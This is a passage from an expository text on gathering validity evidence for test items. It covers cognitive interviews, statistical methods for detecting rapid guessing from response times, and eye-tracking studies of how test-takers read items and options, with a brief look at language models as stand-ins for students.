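| Playtesting | Discuss early mock-ups of items with observers or each other | 110 | $674,411 |
| Cognitive interviews | Think aloud while answering draft items, then answer probes | 98 | $955,364 |
| Small-scale tryouts | Work through draft items in silence | 400 | $1,029,068 |

The Center planned to interview five to seven students for each set of items. For reading items, students would think aloud while answering the questions but not while reading the passage, since it is hard to read and talk at once. The Center also planned to interview 30 students, 10 teachers and 5 school administrators about NAEP's survey questions on topics such as school climate and technology use. In these interviews, interviewers would use only probes.

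Staff would compare the students' remarks, actions and answers to probes, look for patterns on each item and recommend changes. They wanted to know whether an item called on the intended knowledge and skills, and whether anything in its content or presentation confused students. The interviews about survey questions would also help staff choose which ones to pilot.

### What the interviewer says

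The National Center for Education Statistics' *Cognitive Interviews and Tryouts Protocols* (2016) contains the script for interviews about NAEP science items. The interviewer tells the student, "Instead of working quietly, I want you to tell me what you are thinking". The interviewer then demonstrates by choosing the two most similar animals from a beetle, a mouse, a crab, a dolphin and a cow. The student practises on a similar question before starting the real items.

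If the student is silent for five to ten seconds, the interviewer can ask, "What's going on in your head right now?" This is close to Ericsson and Simon's "keep talking". But the script also lets the interviewer ask, "Can you explain what you mean by that?" while the student is still working. In the demonstration, too, the interviewer chooses the mouse and the cow, gives reasons for the choice and concludes, "that is how I made my decision". A student who copies this will justify her answers, which Ericsson and Simon's instructions are meant to prevent.

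After the task, the interviewer asks whether the student has studied the topic before, then asks up to three questions about the task. The student also answers about seven multiple-choice science questions. The science questions are a sensible addition because they help staff tell whether a student struggled with the wording of the task or with the science. Other students work silently and report on their thinking afterwards, prompted by a replay.

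The script should work well for finding confusing items, but its records are weaker evidence of how students would have solved those items on their own.

### Matching the technique to the claim

Arieli-Attali and colleagues recommend uninterrupted thinking aloud when a test developer claims that an item makes students reason in a certain way. They expect probes to work better when the developer only wants to know whether students understand a word, because students may not mention the word on their own. Their classification includes think-aloud sessions, cognitive interviews, retrospective probing and usability testing. Usability testing uses probes during and after a computer-based task to find problems with the interface.

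In work from 2003 and 2004, Ferrara and colleagues examined 20 items from a state science test. Two items required different thinking from what the developers had intended, and another 11 partly did. Some of the discrepancies came from seemingly simple choices of words. In a 2000 study, Katz, Bennett and Berger used think-aloud sessions to find out why the difficulty of some mathematics items from the SAT, a US college admission test, depended on whether they had answer options. They expected the format to affect difficulty by changing students' strategies, but the transcripts suggested that how students understood the problem affected both strategy and difficulty.

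Arieli-Attali and colleagues' advice to keep the two purposes in separate sessions seems stricter than necessary. If a student thinks aloud through the whole set of items before any probes, the probes cannot affect how she solves them, provided she doesn't know what they will be about. However, she will remember less about the early items by the time she is asked about them. The NAEP plan allows this arrangement, but it also allows probes after each item, which could affect how she solves later ones.

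### The Voluntary National Tests

The Voluntary National Tests were planned US tests of grade 4 reading and grade 8 mathematics. In 1998, the contractor, the American Institutes for Research (AIR), used cognitive laboratories to help develop the tests. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Voluntary National Tests* (1999) describes how this went.

Between May and July 1998, AIR tried out 584 of more than 3,000 draft items. Reading sessions involved 234 students, and mathematics sessions involved 196. Each packet of items had at most nine interviews. Students first thought aloud with only neutral prompts, and interviewers then asked direct questions about each item.

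Before the interviews, staff tried to work out how a student might reach a right or wrong answer for good or bad reasons. For the algebra item from the first section, 3(x − 2) = x + 8, the possibilities might include these:

| | Student can rearrange equations | Student cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Rearranges and gets 7 | Guesses D |
| Wrong answer | Gets 7 but marks the wrong letter | Forgets to multiply the 2 and gets 5 |

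If several students in a cognitive laboratory can do the algebra an item requires but still get it wrong, the item probably needs fixing. A pilot test would record their wrong answers, but not whether they could do the algebra.

The sessions ran into practical problems. AIR was still revising the training while interviews were under way, and interviewers at one site were about two weeks behind with their written summaries. Students always saw the items in a packet in the same order, so tiredness and lack of time affected their work on the last items most. The item writers had not yet received any findings from the laboratories by the time of the item reviews in early July.

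The National Research Council could not determine whether the laboratories had improved the items more than ordinary review would have. Students saw the items before reviewers had finished checking them, so the laboratories found many faults that a reviewer could have found more cheaply.

In late July, the evaluators looked at the files for a sample of 90 mathematics items. Of the items with laboratory results on file, 52 per cent had a recommended change to the item or its scoring rules. But at least one ordinary reviewer had recommended revising about 90 per cent of the sampled items, so the laboratories may have found little that the reviewers had missed. A better test of the laboratories' value would be to finish the reviews first, send only some of the surviving items to a laboratory, and compare how the two groups do in the pilot.

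Some developers show students unreviewed items. *Test Designers Seek Help of Students, One at a Time* (Gewertz, 2012) describes a project of 945 sessions by Smarter Balanced, a group of 25 states developing shared school tests. Its staff used unreviewed items because they wanted to learn what kinds of words and phrases confuse students, and a reviewer might have removed these. This approach makes sense for writing guidelines for future items, but it is an expensive way to correct individual ones.

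### Students with disabilities and English learners

Reviewers may find it especially hard to predict what will confuse students whose experience differs from their own. In *Using the Think Aloud Method (Cognitive Labs) To Evaluate Test Design*, Johnstone, Bottsford-Miller and Thompson (2006) studied 12 mathematics items from state tests, chosen because test results had shown them to be particularly hard for students with disabilities and English learners.

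The participants were students with learning disabilities, deaf and hard-of-hearing students, students with cognitive disabilities, English learners, and a comparison group of students who had no disability and were proficient in English. The researchers waited for ten seconds of silence before reminding a student to keep talking, and they asked questions after each item.

They found design problems in nine of the 12 items. In one, the font made 1 and 7 look so alike that five students copied numbers wrongly, although they could do the addition. In another, a workspace divided the instructions in two, and four students read only the part above it. Three of the four were English learners, and the other was deaf or hard of hearing.

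Of the remaining three items, one was simply too hard for the students, and the sessions did not show why students struggled with the other two. Students with cognitive disabilities had great difficulty describing their thinking, both while working on the items and afterwards. Johnstone and colleagues used these students' reports sparingly and suggested that they might do better with examiners they knew.

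The figure of nine out of 12 is weak evidence about state tests in general, because the researchers had picked items that were already causing trouble. Design problems also don't explain every wrong answer. On the item with the confusing font, 29 of 39 students answered incorrectly, and the font accounts for five of those errors. The comparison group ran into some of the same problems, so the study is good evidence that the items needed work but much weaker evidence that they were unfair to a particular group.

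In accessibility studies, it helps to watch students as well as listen to them. In one Smarter Balanced session, a 12-year-old English learner tried mathematics problems with pop-up translations of some words. She didn't click on "tile", although she said afterwards that she hadn't understood it. From her clicks alone, the researchers might have concluded that she knew the word. In a later problem, she clicked on several words that had no translation. The researchers wondered whether students would need to practise using the feature before the test.

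### What five students can show

A single student can show that an item has a fault. If a student reads a 7 as a 1, for example, the developer can look at the page, see why and change the font.

The more students a fault affects, the more likely a laboratory is to catch it. If a fault affects a proportion *p* of students, the chance that at least one of *n* students will run into it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for the numbers of students used in the laboratories for NAEP and the Voluntary National Tests.

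| Students affected by the fault | 5 interviews | 7 interviews | 9 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 30% | 37% |
| 10% | 41% | 52% | 61% |
| 30% | 83% | 92% | 96% |

Five interviews will therefore probably catch a common fault but miss one that affects a tenth of students. These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the students are a random sample and the interviewer always notices the fault. In practice, developers recruit volunteers who live near their offices, and some students don't mention what confuses them.

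Small samples are much worse at showing how common a fault is. If one student in five misreads an item, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the proportion of all students who would misread it is about 1 to 72 per cent. Even if 45 per cent of all students would misread the item, a sample of five would include none of them about one time in 20.

Faults that affect only one group are even harder to catch. Suppose one of seven students in a NAEP interview study is an English learner, and an item contains an idiom that confuses half of all English learners but nobody else. The study then has only a 50 per cent chance of finding the problem, however many students from other groups it includes. The NAEP plan calls for a mix of students but rightly states that the results will not measure differences between groups.

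A cognitive laboratory can also produce false alarms. If an interviewer asks whether any words were confusing, a student trying to be helpful may name one that caused her no trouble. Changing the item for that reason may not improve it, and may introduce a new fault. Important changes are therefore worth checking with new students, and the pilot test can help estimate how many students a remaining problem affects.

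### Language models as stand-ins for students

Interviews are slow and expensive, so a developer might want to have a language model play the student. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) tested how closely a model's remarks resemble those of real learners. The study used 630 remarks by 10 students solving chemistry problems in tutoring software. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, was told to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. In one condition it saw only the previous remark, and in the other it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

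The model wrote much more than the students, and its remarks followed much more closely from what came before. When one student said, "Let's get the second hint", the model continued with an explanation of the whole solution. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, the model's remarks averaged 0.16 against the students' actual remarks, or 0.19 with the additional context. It is hard to judge how low these scores are without knowing how similar two students' remarks would be.

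GPT-4.1 also estimated the chance that the student would get the next step right. The students succeeded on about 36 per cent of steps, but the model's average estimate was 69 per cent, rising to 83 per cent with the additional context. When it answered yes or no, it predicted success on 42 per cent of steps without the additional context and 56 per cent with it. Either way, it was barely better than chance at telling which steps the students would get right. A smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B, showed the same general pattern.

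These defects are serious in a stand-in for a test-taker because a developer needs to know where students hesitate, misread or give up, and the model tended to skip those moments. Relying on the model would probably make a faulty item look clearer and easier than it is. A model that receives the item as plain text also doesn't see the font, so it cannot misread a 1 that looks like a 7.

The experiment was small, covered one subject and used a short, simple prompt. Borchers and colleagues suggest that training on real think-aloud transcripts might help, and newer models may do better. The results don't support replacing the students with a model. Developers could still use one to look for ambiguous wording before the interviews, though this experiment did not test that use.

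### How often response-process evidence is reported

Published evidence on response processes is scarce. In *Sources of Validity Evidence for Educational and Psychological Tests* (2008), Cizek, Rosenberg and Koons examined 283 tests reviewed in the sixteenth *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, a standard collection of test reviews. Only 1.8 per cent, or about five tests, had validity evidence based on response processes. Zumbo and Chan's 2014 collection, *Validity and Validation in Social, Behavioral, and Health Sciences*, surveyed published validation research in a range of fields and also found such evidence to be rare.

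In a more recent review, *Gathering Validity Evidence to Support Mathematics Education Scholarship*, Bostic, Krupa and colleagues searched research from 2000 to 2020 for validity evidence on measures used in mathematics education. They found 278 articles with such evidence for 190 instruments and counted 585 separate pieces of evidence, including evidence of reliability.

| Area | Pieces of evidence | Based on response processes |
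|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 231 | 27 (11.7%) |
| Secondary school | 32 | 3 (9.4%) |
| Statistics | 178 | 13 (7.3%) |
| Teacher education | 144 | 6 (4.2%) |
| All | 585 | 49 (8.4%) |

The 8.4 per cent is not comparable with Cizek and colleagues' 1.8 per cent, because it is a share of the pieces of evidence, not of the tests. Still, even if each of the 49 pieces concerned a different instrument, only about a quarter of the 190 instruments would have any response-process evidence.

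The most common kind of evidence was students' written work, which made up 19 of the 49 pieces. On the algebra item, written work could show whether a student rearranged the equation or tried the options. It would help less if the student worked mentally or guessed.

### Why the rates are low

Cost is one likely reason. The NAEP interviews on mathematics and reading items would have cost about $9,700 per student, including preparation, analysis and reporting. But the National Center for Education Statistics' *Request for Clearance for 2011-2012 Cognitive Interview Studies of NAEP Cognitive Items* (2011) put the cost of a study with 60 students at $68,000, or about $1,100 each. That study used paper booklets to compare standard reading material with a more accessible version.

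Arieli-Attali and colleagues cite two further reasons from a 2004 article by Leighton: specialists in educational measurement usually have no training in cognitive psychology, and many do not trust students to describe their own thinking. There is also little agreement on what counts as an adequate study. The NAEP plan notes that there is no consensus on how many people to interview.

Test developers keep items secret so that they can reuse them, which limits what researchers can publish even when their results are good. Johnstone and colleagues could not print the items they studied, and the outside experts who examined the Voluntary National Tests had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Readers therefore cannot check the reported faults against the items.

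Much of the work also stays within the organisation that did it. NAEP staff planned to combine their notes from each playtesting session into a working document, with no formal analysis. Bostic and colleagues suspect that validity evidence is sometimes cut from articles during editing. The reporting rates therefore probably understate, by an unknown amount, how often developers talk to students.

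Some uses of a test make no claim about how people reach their answers, so a missing response-process study is not always a failing. But 73 per cent of the articles in the mathematics-education review made no explicit validity claim, so readers could not tell whether such evidence was needed. Developers could improve on this without revealing any items by publishing what they claim about students' thinking, how many students they interviewed, what kinds of faults they found and how many items they changed.

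## Response times and rapid guessing

A cognitive laboratory shows how a handful of students solve an item, while a computer-based test can record how long every student spends on every item without anyone having to question them. These times can show that a student answered too quickly to have read the item, but not what method she used.

### Two humps

On a low-stakes test, where the result has few or no consequences for the test-taker, a graph of the response times for one item can have a narrow hump in the first few seconds and a wider one over the time people need to read the item and work out an answer. In 1997, Schnipke and Scrams explained such graphs as a mixture of solution behaviour, in which people try to solve the item, and rapid guessing, in which they answer too fast to have read and considered it. Their statistical model, which *Testing the within state distribution in mixture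 models* describes as the earliest of its kind, used only the response times, not whether the answers were right.

Schnipke and Scrams studied high-stakes tests with tight time limits, where people guessed rapidly near the end because time was running out. In 2005, Wise and Kong found rapid guesses throughout low-stakes tests that gave people plenty of time, which suggests a lack of motivation. The right remedy depends on the cause, because more time can help people who are running out of it but would do little for a student who doesn't care about the result. Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020) mentions a randomised experiment on a licensing examination for doctors, in which people scored higher when they had more time, especially low scorers.

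In a chapter of the same book, Steven Wise and Megan Kuhfeld show the response times of one student who switched repeatedly between solving and guessing on MAP Growth, a school test that adapts to each student's level. To explain the switching, they suppose that a test-taker compares how much work an item appears to need with how much effort she is currently willing and able to give, and guesses if the item seems to need more. This fits the finding that people guess more on items with a lot of reading. However, researchers mostly infer a student's willingness from whether she guessed, so the explanation is hard to test on an individual student.

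### Where to put the threshold

Researchers set a time threshold for each item and classify answers at or below it as rapid guesses and slower ones as solution behaviour. Response times for the two usually overlap, so any threshold will misclassify some answers. In an invented example by Wise and Kuhfeld, hardly anyone takes more than 10 seconds to make a rapid guess, and nobody solves the item in under 5. A 5-second threshold would miss the slower guesses, while a 10-second threshold would also count the fastest solutions as guesses.

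In the simplest method, visual inspection, a researcher looks at the graph and puts the threshold in the dip between the humps. If only a few people guess, or if the guessers glance at the item first, the small hump may disappear into the side of the large one. The researcher then sees no dip and counts all the guesses as solution behaviour.

Wise and Ma's method from 2012 sets the threshold at a percentage of the item's mean response time, often 10 per cent. It doesn't require the response times to form two peaks, but the mean includes the guesses, so more guessing lowers the threshold. Suppose solvers average 50 seconds and guessers 3 seconds. If a fifth of students guess, the mean is 40.6 seconds and the threshold is about 4 seconds, which is long enough to catch a typical guess. If half of them guess, the mean falls to 26.5 seconds and the threshold to about 2.7 seconds, which is too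 short. Calculating the mean from a more motivated group would avoid this problem. The method can also flag a student as guessing when they know the answer to a wordy question without reading all of it.

A third method uses accuracy to set the threshold. The researcher calculates the proportion of correct answers among those given within one second, within two seconds and so on, and sets the threshold where this proportion rises above chance, which is 25 per cent for four options. On a hard item, however, people who try to solve it may also be right only about 25 per cent of the time, so the threshold can be set so late that their answers are also classed as guesses. The method can also fail to find a threshold if guessers favour the option that happens to be correct, because their accuracy is then above chance from the start.

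*Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on simulated data, where it was known which answers were guesses. The methods included automated visual inspection, the accuracy method and a method that fits two overlapping curves to the response times and sets the threshold at the low point between the two peaks. The study did not include Wise and Ma's method.

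The table shows the average number of errors per 1,000 answers when 100 of them were rapid guesses. A typical solver took 1.8 seconds. A typical guess took 0.09 seconds when the humps were far apart and 0.67 seconds when they were close together.

| Method | Far apart: solvers flagged | Far apart: guesses missed | Close together: solvers flagged | Close together: guesses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
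| Best possible threshold | 2 | 13 | 4 | 56 |
| Automated visual inspection | 1 | 16 | Almost never found a threshold | Almost never found a threshold |
| Accuracy above chance | 21 | 26 | 19 | 59 |
| Two fitted curves | 1 | 17 | 1 | 67 |

These averages exclude samples in which a method found no usable threshold. The accuracy method found none in about a fifth of the samples with humps far apart and nearly a quarter of those with humps close together. It also set a usable threshold in 13.6 per cent of samples that contained no rapid guessing, which the curve-fitting method almost never did.

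When the humps were close together, even the best possible threshold missed more than half of the guesses. This result is probably too pessimistic, because about a quarter of the simulated guesses took longer than a typical solver takes. Holopainen and colleagues question whether real rapid guesses would take that long. They recommend a procedure that combines curve fitting with the accuracy method. But their simulation favours curve fitting, because they generated the times from the same kind of curves that the method fits.

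Threshold methods are harder to judge on real data because nobody knows for certain who guessed. In a 2025 study of a vocabulary test with two-option items, Holopainen and colleagues used students' reaction times on a separate, simple choice task as an approximate standard, because nobody could properly answer an item faster than they could make a simple choice. By this standard, the threshold methods misclassified between 8.0 and 16.4 per cent of answers. But the standard could not identify people who glanced at an item, saw that they didn't know the answer and guessed. Most threshold methods make more errors by missing guesses than by flagging genuine answers, so published rates of rapid guessing are probably too low.

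### Evidence that fast answers are guesses

If fast answers are guesses, they should be right about as often as chance would predict. Wise and Kuhfeld checked this with more than 200,000 answers to a MAP Growth reading item with a threshold of 9.48 seconds. Answers faster than the threshold were right about 28 per cent of the time. Answers given between the threshold and 20 seconds were right 42 per cent of the time, and accuracy stayed between 35 and 50 per cent for longer times.

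Wise and Kuhfeld regard the jump in accuracy as a sign of two different response processes. The intervals are too wide to show how sudden the change is, since a steep but gradual rise between 5 and 15 seconds could look the same. Their next comparison, which divided the students into five equal groups by overall test performance, is more convincing. Among the slower answers to the item, higher-scoring groups were right more often. Among the rapid guesses, accuracy was almost the same in the top four groups, so a correct guess gave very little information about a student's ability.

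Rapid guessers can favour some options over others even when their accuracy is close to chance. On 15 MAP Growth reading items, they chose option B between 30 and 40 per cent of the time, whether or not it was correct, and option D only 10 to 20 per cent of the time. They were therefore right about a third of the time when B was correct and about a seventh of the time when D was.

Better students can also be better at guessing on some items. They may already know the fact that a question about a reading passage asks for. If a geometry item asks which flat pattern folds into a cube, a student can rule out any pattern without six squares and never imagine the folding. Such guesses take some knowledge, but not necessarily the skill the item is meant to measure.

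Rapid guessing is also more common on later items, among boys, and among older pupils, and it varies with the time of day. These patterns fit the view that rapid guessing reflects low effort, but they don't rule out other causes. For example, students may guess on items with a lot of reading because they are bored or because they read poorly.

Researchers can also ask people at the end of a test how hard they tried, but a single answer doesn't show where in the test someone stopped trying, and a person who thinks she did badly may say she made little effort. Response times avoid these problems but are only an indirect sign of effort.

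### Response-time effort

In 2005, Wise and Kong introduced response-time effort, which is the share of items that a person answers with solution behaviour:

response-time effort = items answered more slowly than their thresholds / all items

Suppose a student takes a test of 40 items with four options each. She gets 27 right and makes 6 rapid guesses. Her response-time effort is 34/40 = .85, and her raw proportion correct is 27/40 = .675. Six guesses should produce about 1.5 correct answers, which leaves about 25.5 on the 34 items she tried to solve, an accuracy of about .75.

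A researcher could check the test's records to see how many of the six guesses were right. If none were, her accuracy on the other items would be 27/34, or .79, and if three were, it would be 24/34, or .71. If the thresholds miss three of her six guesses, her response-time effort rises to .925 and her estimated accuracy falls to about .71.

The measure works best for multiple-choice tests in which people must answer each item before moving on. A single time threshold is harder to interpret if they can skip an item and return to it, or have to type an answer. For that reason, Wise and Gao (2017) proposed a broader procedure in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*.

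### Scoring without the guesses

The corrected proportion of .75 treats all items as equally hard. But if students tend to guess on the harder items, the ones they try to solve will be easier than the test as a whole. The effort-moderated model, which Wise and DeMars introduced in *An Application of Item Response Time* (2006), takes the difficulty of each item into account. It belongs to item response theory, a family of models that predict a person's chance of getting each item right:

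P = s × [c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))] + (1 − s) × g

- P is the probability that this person answers this item correctly.
- s is 1 if the response time was above the item's threshold and 0 if it was not.
- θ (theta) is the person's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability.
- c is the chance that someone of very low ability gets the item right while trying to solve it.
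- g is the chance of a correct rapid guess, usually one divided by the number of options.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

On an item with a = 1, b = 0 and c = .25, a student with an ability of 1 has about a .80 chance of success if she tries to solve it. If she guesses rapidly, s is 0, so the first part of the formula disappears and her chance is g, or .25. Since g does not depend on ability, a wrong guess does not lower her estimated ability, though it would in a standard model.

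On an adaptive test, scoring the guesses this way afterwards does not fully undo their effect. A rapid guess is usually wrong, so the program may already have given the student easier items than she needed.

### When removing guesses introduces bias

Removing rapid guesses assumes that they give no information about ability, and that the student would have done as well on those items as on the others, after allowing for difficulty. In the 40-item example, this is reasonable if she guessed because she was bored. But if she looked at each of the six items, saw that she couldn't do it and guessed, more effort would not have helped her. In that case her raw score of .675 was fair and the corrected .75 is too high. The effort-moderated model has the same problem, because it allows for items that are hard for everyone but not for her knowledge of which items she couldn't do.

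Researchers can also leave out everyone whose response-time effort is low, but this can distort a group's average if weaker students guess more. Suppose half of a school's students would score 80 per cent with full effort and the other half 50 per cent, for a true average of 65. If researchers remove a tenth of the stronger half and three tenths of the weaker half, the remaining students' full-effort scores average almost 67. Wise and Kuhfeld report that some studies found no relation between rapid guessing and achievement, while others found more guessing among low achievers.

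Leaving rapid guesses in the data can be just as misleading, especially in international comparisons. Suppose students in two countries would get 65 per cent of four-option items right with full effort. In one country they guess rapidly on 2 per cent of items, and in the other on 10 per cent, which Holopainen and colleagues give as the average for low-stakes tests. The expected scores would be 64.2 and 61 per cent, although the students are equally able.

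International assessments usually describe groups of students using plausible values, which are several random draws from the range of abilities that fit a student's answers and background. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* (2026) examines how to handle rapid guesses when estimating these values. It divides methods for detecting rapid guesses into those that set a threshold and those that model the response times.

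### Modelling the time itself

A threshold is the same for everyone, although some people work faster than others. The psychometrician Wim van der Linden proposed a model that allows for such differences:

ln T = β − τ + ε

- T is the time this person takes on this item, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- β (beta) is the item's time intensity, or how long it tends to take.
- τ (tau) is the person's speed.
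- ε (epsilon) is the remaining variation, which the model assumes to be normally distributed with a mean of 0. Its standard deviation can differ from item to item.

The model uses logarithms because response times cannot fall below zero and a few are usually very long. Times whose logarithms are normally distributed have a lognormal distribution, which gives the model its name.

Suppose an item takes a person of average speed (τ = 0) about 60 seconds, so that β is ln 60, or 4.09. A fast student with τ = 0.3 should then take about 44 seconds, and a slow one with τ = −0.3 about 81 seconds. If ε has a standard deviation of 0.4, an answer after 4 seconds is six standard deviations below the prediction for the fast student, so it is almost certainly not solution behaviour. An answer after 20 seconds is more suspicious in the slow student, because it is three and a half standard deviations below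 the prediction for that student but only two below the prediction for the fast one.

Van der Linden combined this model with an item response model and allowed speed and ability to be correlated. If they are, response times can make the estimates of ability more precise. The basic version assumes that a person works at a constant speed throughout the test. Students who switch between solving and guessing violate this assumption, so researchers have extended the model with separate distributions for the two behaviours.

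### What a slow answer means

Response times are much better evidence that a student did not try to solve an item than that they did. Wise and Kuhfeld have since suggested that disengaged students may also make semi-rapid guesses or give an item only part of their attention. If these students take longer than the rapid-guessing threshold, their answers count as solution behaviour.

Even when a student tries, a slow answer may reflect care, confusion or distraction. The length of a language model's chain of thought is similarly ambiguous.

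A fast answer above the threshold is also hard to interpret. A student who solves 3(x − 2) = x + 8 in 12 seconds may be very good at algebra, or she may have seen the item before. More able people don't always work faster, and in some large-scale assessments they have worked more slowly. In PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills, the relation between time on task and success depends on the type of task.

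Response times can also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the construct, a concern Zumbo and colleagues raise about disability and neurodiversity. A student with dyslexia may take longer to read a mathematics item but then solve it the same way as her classmates. A researcher who treats her slow answers as a sign of poor mathematics would be penalizing her for her reading difficulty. In a 2020 study, Ercikan and colleagues compared the response times of English learners and other students by adapting a standard method for detecting items on which groups of equal ability perform differently. Zumbo and colleagues support checks of this kind but are not convinced that methods designed for scores work equally well for times.

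## Eye tracking of how test-takers read items and options

Response time measures only how long a student spent on a whole item. An eye tracker also records how long the student looked at each part and in what order, so it can distinguish students who took the same time but worked in different ways.

### What an eye tracker records

Most eye trackers film the eyes with an infrared camera and calculate where on the screen the person is looking. The researcher first calibrates the tracker by having the person look at known points on the screen. The camera then takes between 60 and 1,000 pictures a second, depending on the device.

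A reader's eyes rest in one place for roughly a quarter of a second, called a fixation, and then jump to another, a movement called a saccade. Researchers divide a test item into areas of interest. In a multiple-choice item, one area usually covers the stem (the question and any information that comes with it) and others cover the options. Software adds up the time the eyes spend in each area and counts the transitions between areas.

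Interpreting these records depends on the eye-mind assumption, which Just and Carpenter stated in 1980, that people are processing whatever they are looking at. But readers pick up information from the next word before their eyes reach it, and a student can stare at an equation while thinking about something else. Lindner, Eitel and colleagues (2014) argue in *Tracking the Decision Making Process in Multiple-Choice Assessment* that gaze and attention stay closely linked when people look freely and have an engaging task, such as a test.

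That is a reasonable assumption about attention, but it says little about what people do with what they see. Yaneva, Clauser and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the validity of test scores using response process data*, cite a 1950 study of pilots' eye movements by Fitts and colleagues, who made the same point: the direction of a pilot's gaze gives some idea of his topic, but not of his thoughts about it. (Language models have no gaze. The nearest counterpart is an estimate of how much each part of the input affected the answer.)

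People may also look longer at part of an item simply because of where it is or how detailed it is. De Winter, Dodou and Eisma (2023), in *Responses to Raven matrices*, had 159 people solve 12 of Raven's pattern-completion matrices. Participants fixated more on cells near the centre and on cells with more visual detail.

### Three gaze records for one item

Suppose three students solve the algebra item from the first section, 3(x − 2) = x + 8, on a screen, without paper. The times are invented.

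- The first student rearranges the equation. She looks at it for 28 seconds, finds 7 among the options in 4 seconds, checks it in the equation for 6 seconds and looks at D for 2 seconds as she clicks.
- The second student tries the options. She reads the equation for 5 seconds, then looks at each option for a second and goes back to the equation to test it. These four tests take 30 seconds in all, and she then looks at D for another second as she clicks.
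- The third student guesses after looking at the equation for a second and at D for a second.

| | Rearranges | Tries the options | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 40 s | 40 s | 2 s |
| Transitions between equation and options | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Transitions per second | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Share of time on the equation | 85% | 88% | 50% |
| Share of time before first look at the options | 70% | 13% | 50% |

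A researcher can tell the first two students apart by their transitions and by when they first look at the options, but not by response time. The share of time spent on the equation doesn't distinguish them either, because testing an option also means looking at the equation. The guesser has the most transitions per second, so a researcher using that measure should remove rapid guesses first.

Real eye-tracking records are messier. A student who intends to rearrange the equation may first glance at the options to see what kind of answer the item requires. Another may remember the equation and test the options without looking back at it. If students work on paper, the tracker can't follow their gaze when they look down.

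### Constructing an answer or eliminating options

Researchers have studied a similar difference in matrix tests for about 50 years. Von Gugelberg (2026), in *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, traces this research to Richard Snow, who recorded people's eye movements as they solved Raven's matrices and then asked them how they had done it. High scorers looked mostly at the matrix. They tended to work out what the missing figure should look like and then find it among the options, a strategy Snow called constructive matching. Lower scorers tended to go back and forth between the matrix and the options, which he called response elimination.

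Elimination can work even when test-takers don't fully understand the pattern. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, which describes a newer matrix test, gives an example in which the cells in the third column gain an extra element. A test-taker can reject any option with fewer elements than the cells in the middle column, whatever the other rules are. Later researchers also found a mixed strategy, in which people work out one rule, reject the options that break it and then look for the next rule.

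Von Gugelberg tracked the eye movements of 300 people on a matrix test with eight options per item. The study used the last three measures in the table above, with the matrix in place of the equation. People with higher reasoning scores made fewer transitions per second, spent a larger share of their time on the matrix and took longer to first look at the options. All three results point to constructive matching.

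The measures agreed less well about what changed during the test:

| | Transitions per second | Share of time on the matrix | Share of time before first look at the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder items | Fewer | Larger | No clear overall change |
| Later items | No clear overall change | Smaller | Larger |

On later items, the second measure suggests less constructive matching and the third suggests more, so a researcher who used only one measure could have reached either conclusion. Von Gugelberg points out that the time to the first look covers only the start of work on an item, while the other two measures also include any checking at the end.

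The link with reasoning scores does not show that constructing answers makes people more successful. The scores apparently came from the same matrix items, and people who see the rule quickly need the options less.

It can also be hard to assign individual records to a strategy. *Taking another look at intelligence and personality using an eye-tracking approach* describes a plan to label typical examples of the two strategies by hand, but clear enough examples were hard to find for each item, possibly because the test was timed.

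### Looking at the option one is about to choose

Lindner and colleagues studied how gaze moves among the options. They gave 21 items about the brain, each with four short options, to 14 psychology students and 12 students of economics or law. Afterwards, the students marked the options they had been unable to rule out. The table shows the average time they spent looking at an option of each kind.

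| | Ruled out | Not ruled out, but not chosen | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | 1.0 s | 1.8 s | 2.2 s |
| Economics and law students | 1.4 s | 2.0 s | 3.1 s |

The researchers also divided the time each student spent on each item into ten equal parts. At first, students looked mostly at the question. Over the last three parts, they looked more and more at the option they were about to choose, while the time they spent on the other options stayed level or fell.

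Students had to click beside their answer, so part of this late shift may come from aiming the mouse. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it, because students favoured the chosen option well before the end. They leave open whether students use the late looks to help form the decision or to check one already made.

The most useful result for validation is that both groups showed the shift, even though the economics and law students must often have been guessing. They averaged only 9.5 correct answers, compared with 15.2 for the psychology students. So if a student's gaze settles on D in the algebra item, she is probably about to choose it, but she may have reached it by algebra, substitution or a hunch.

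Among the psychology students, the share of option time spent on correct answers had a correlation of .85 with the test score. This is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, because people look longest at the option they choose, and high scorers chose the correct one more often. The items students got wrong provide better evidence. On these, the psychology students still gave the correct option 23 per cent of their option time, compared with 19 per cent for the others, which suggests that they had partial knowledge.

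### Gaze as validity evidence for medical items

Researchers can use eye tracking to test a rival explanation of test scores. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the US medical licensing examination, writes items that describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. The scores are meant to reflect how well students reason from the patient's description to the answer, but students might instead succeed by working backwards from the options.

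Yaneva, Clauser and colleagues (2021), in *Using Eye‐Tracking Data as Part of the Validity Argument for Multiple‐Choice Questions*, examined how the presence of options affects medical students' responses to multiple-choice questions. The students read the stem before the options and spent more time on it, according to the summary by Akbaş, Çorbacı and Kahraman (2026) in *Item Processing Patterns of Test-Takers in a Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Test*. A 2022 article by Yaneva's team reported that students who started with the options did relatively poorly.

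For the 2022 study, Yaneva and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 26 final-year medical students as they answered 38 items from one of the Board's self-assessments. They calculated 119 measures for each response, then trained a statistical model on 80 per cent of the responses to predict whether an answer was right, and tested it on the rest. Before wrong answers, students tended to look at the options sooner, return to them more often and spend more time after reaching them than they did before right answers.

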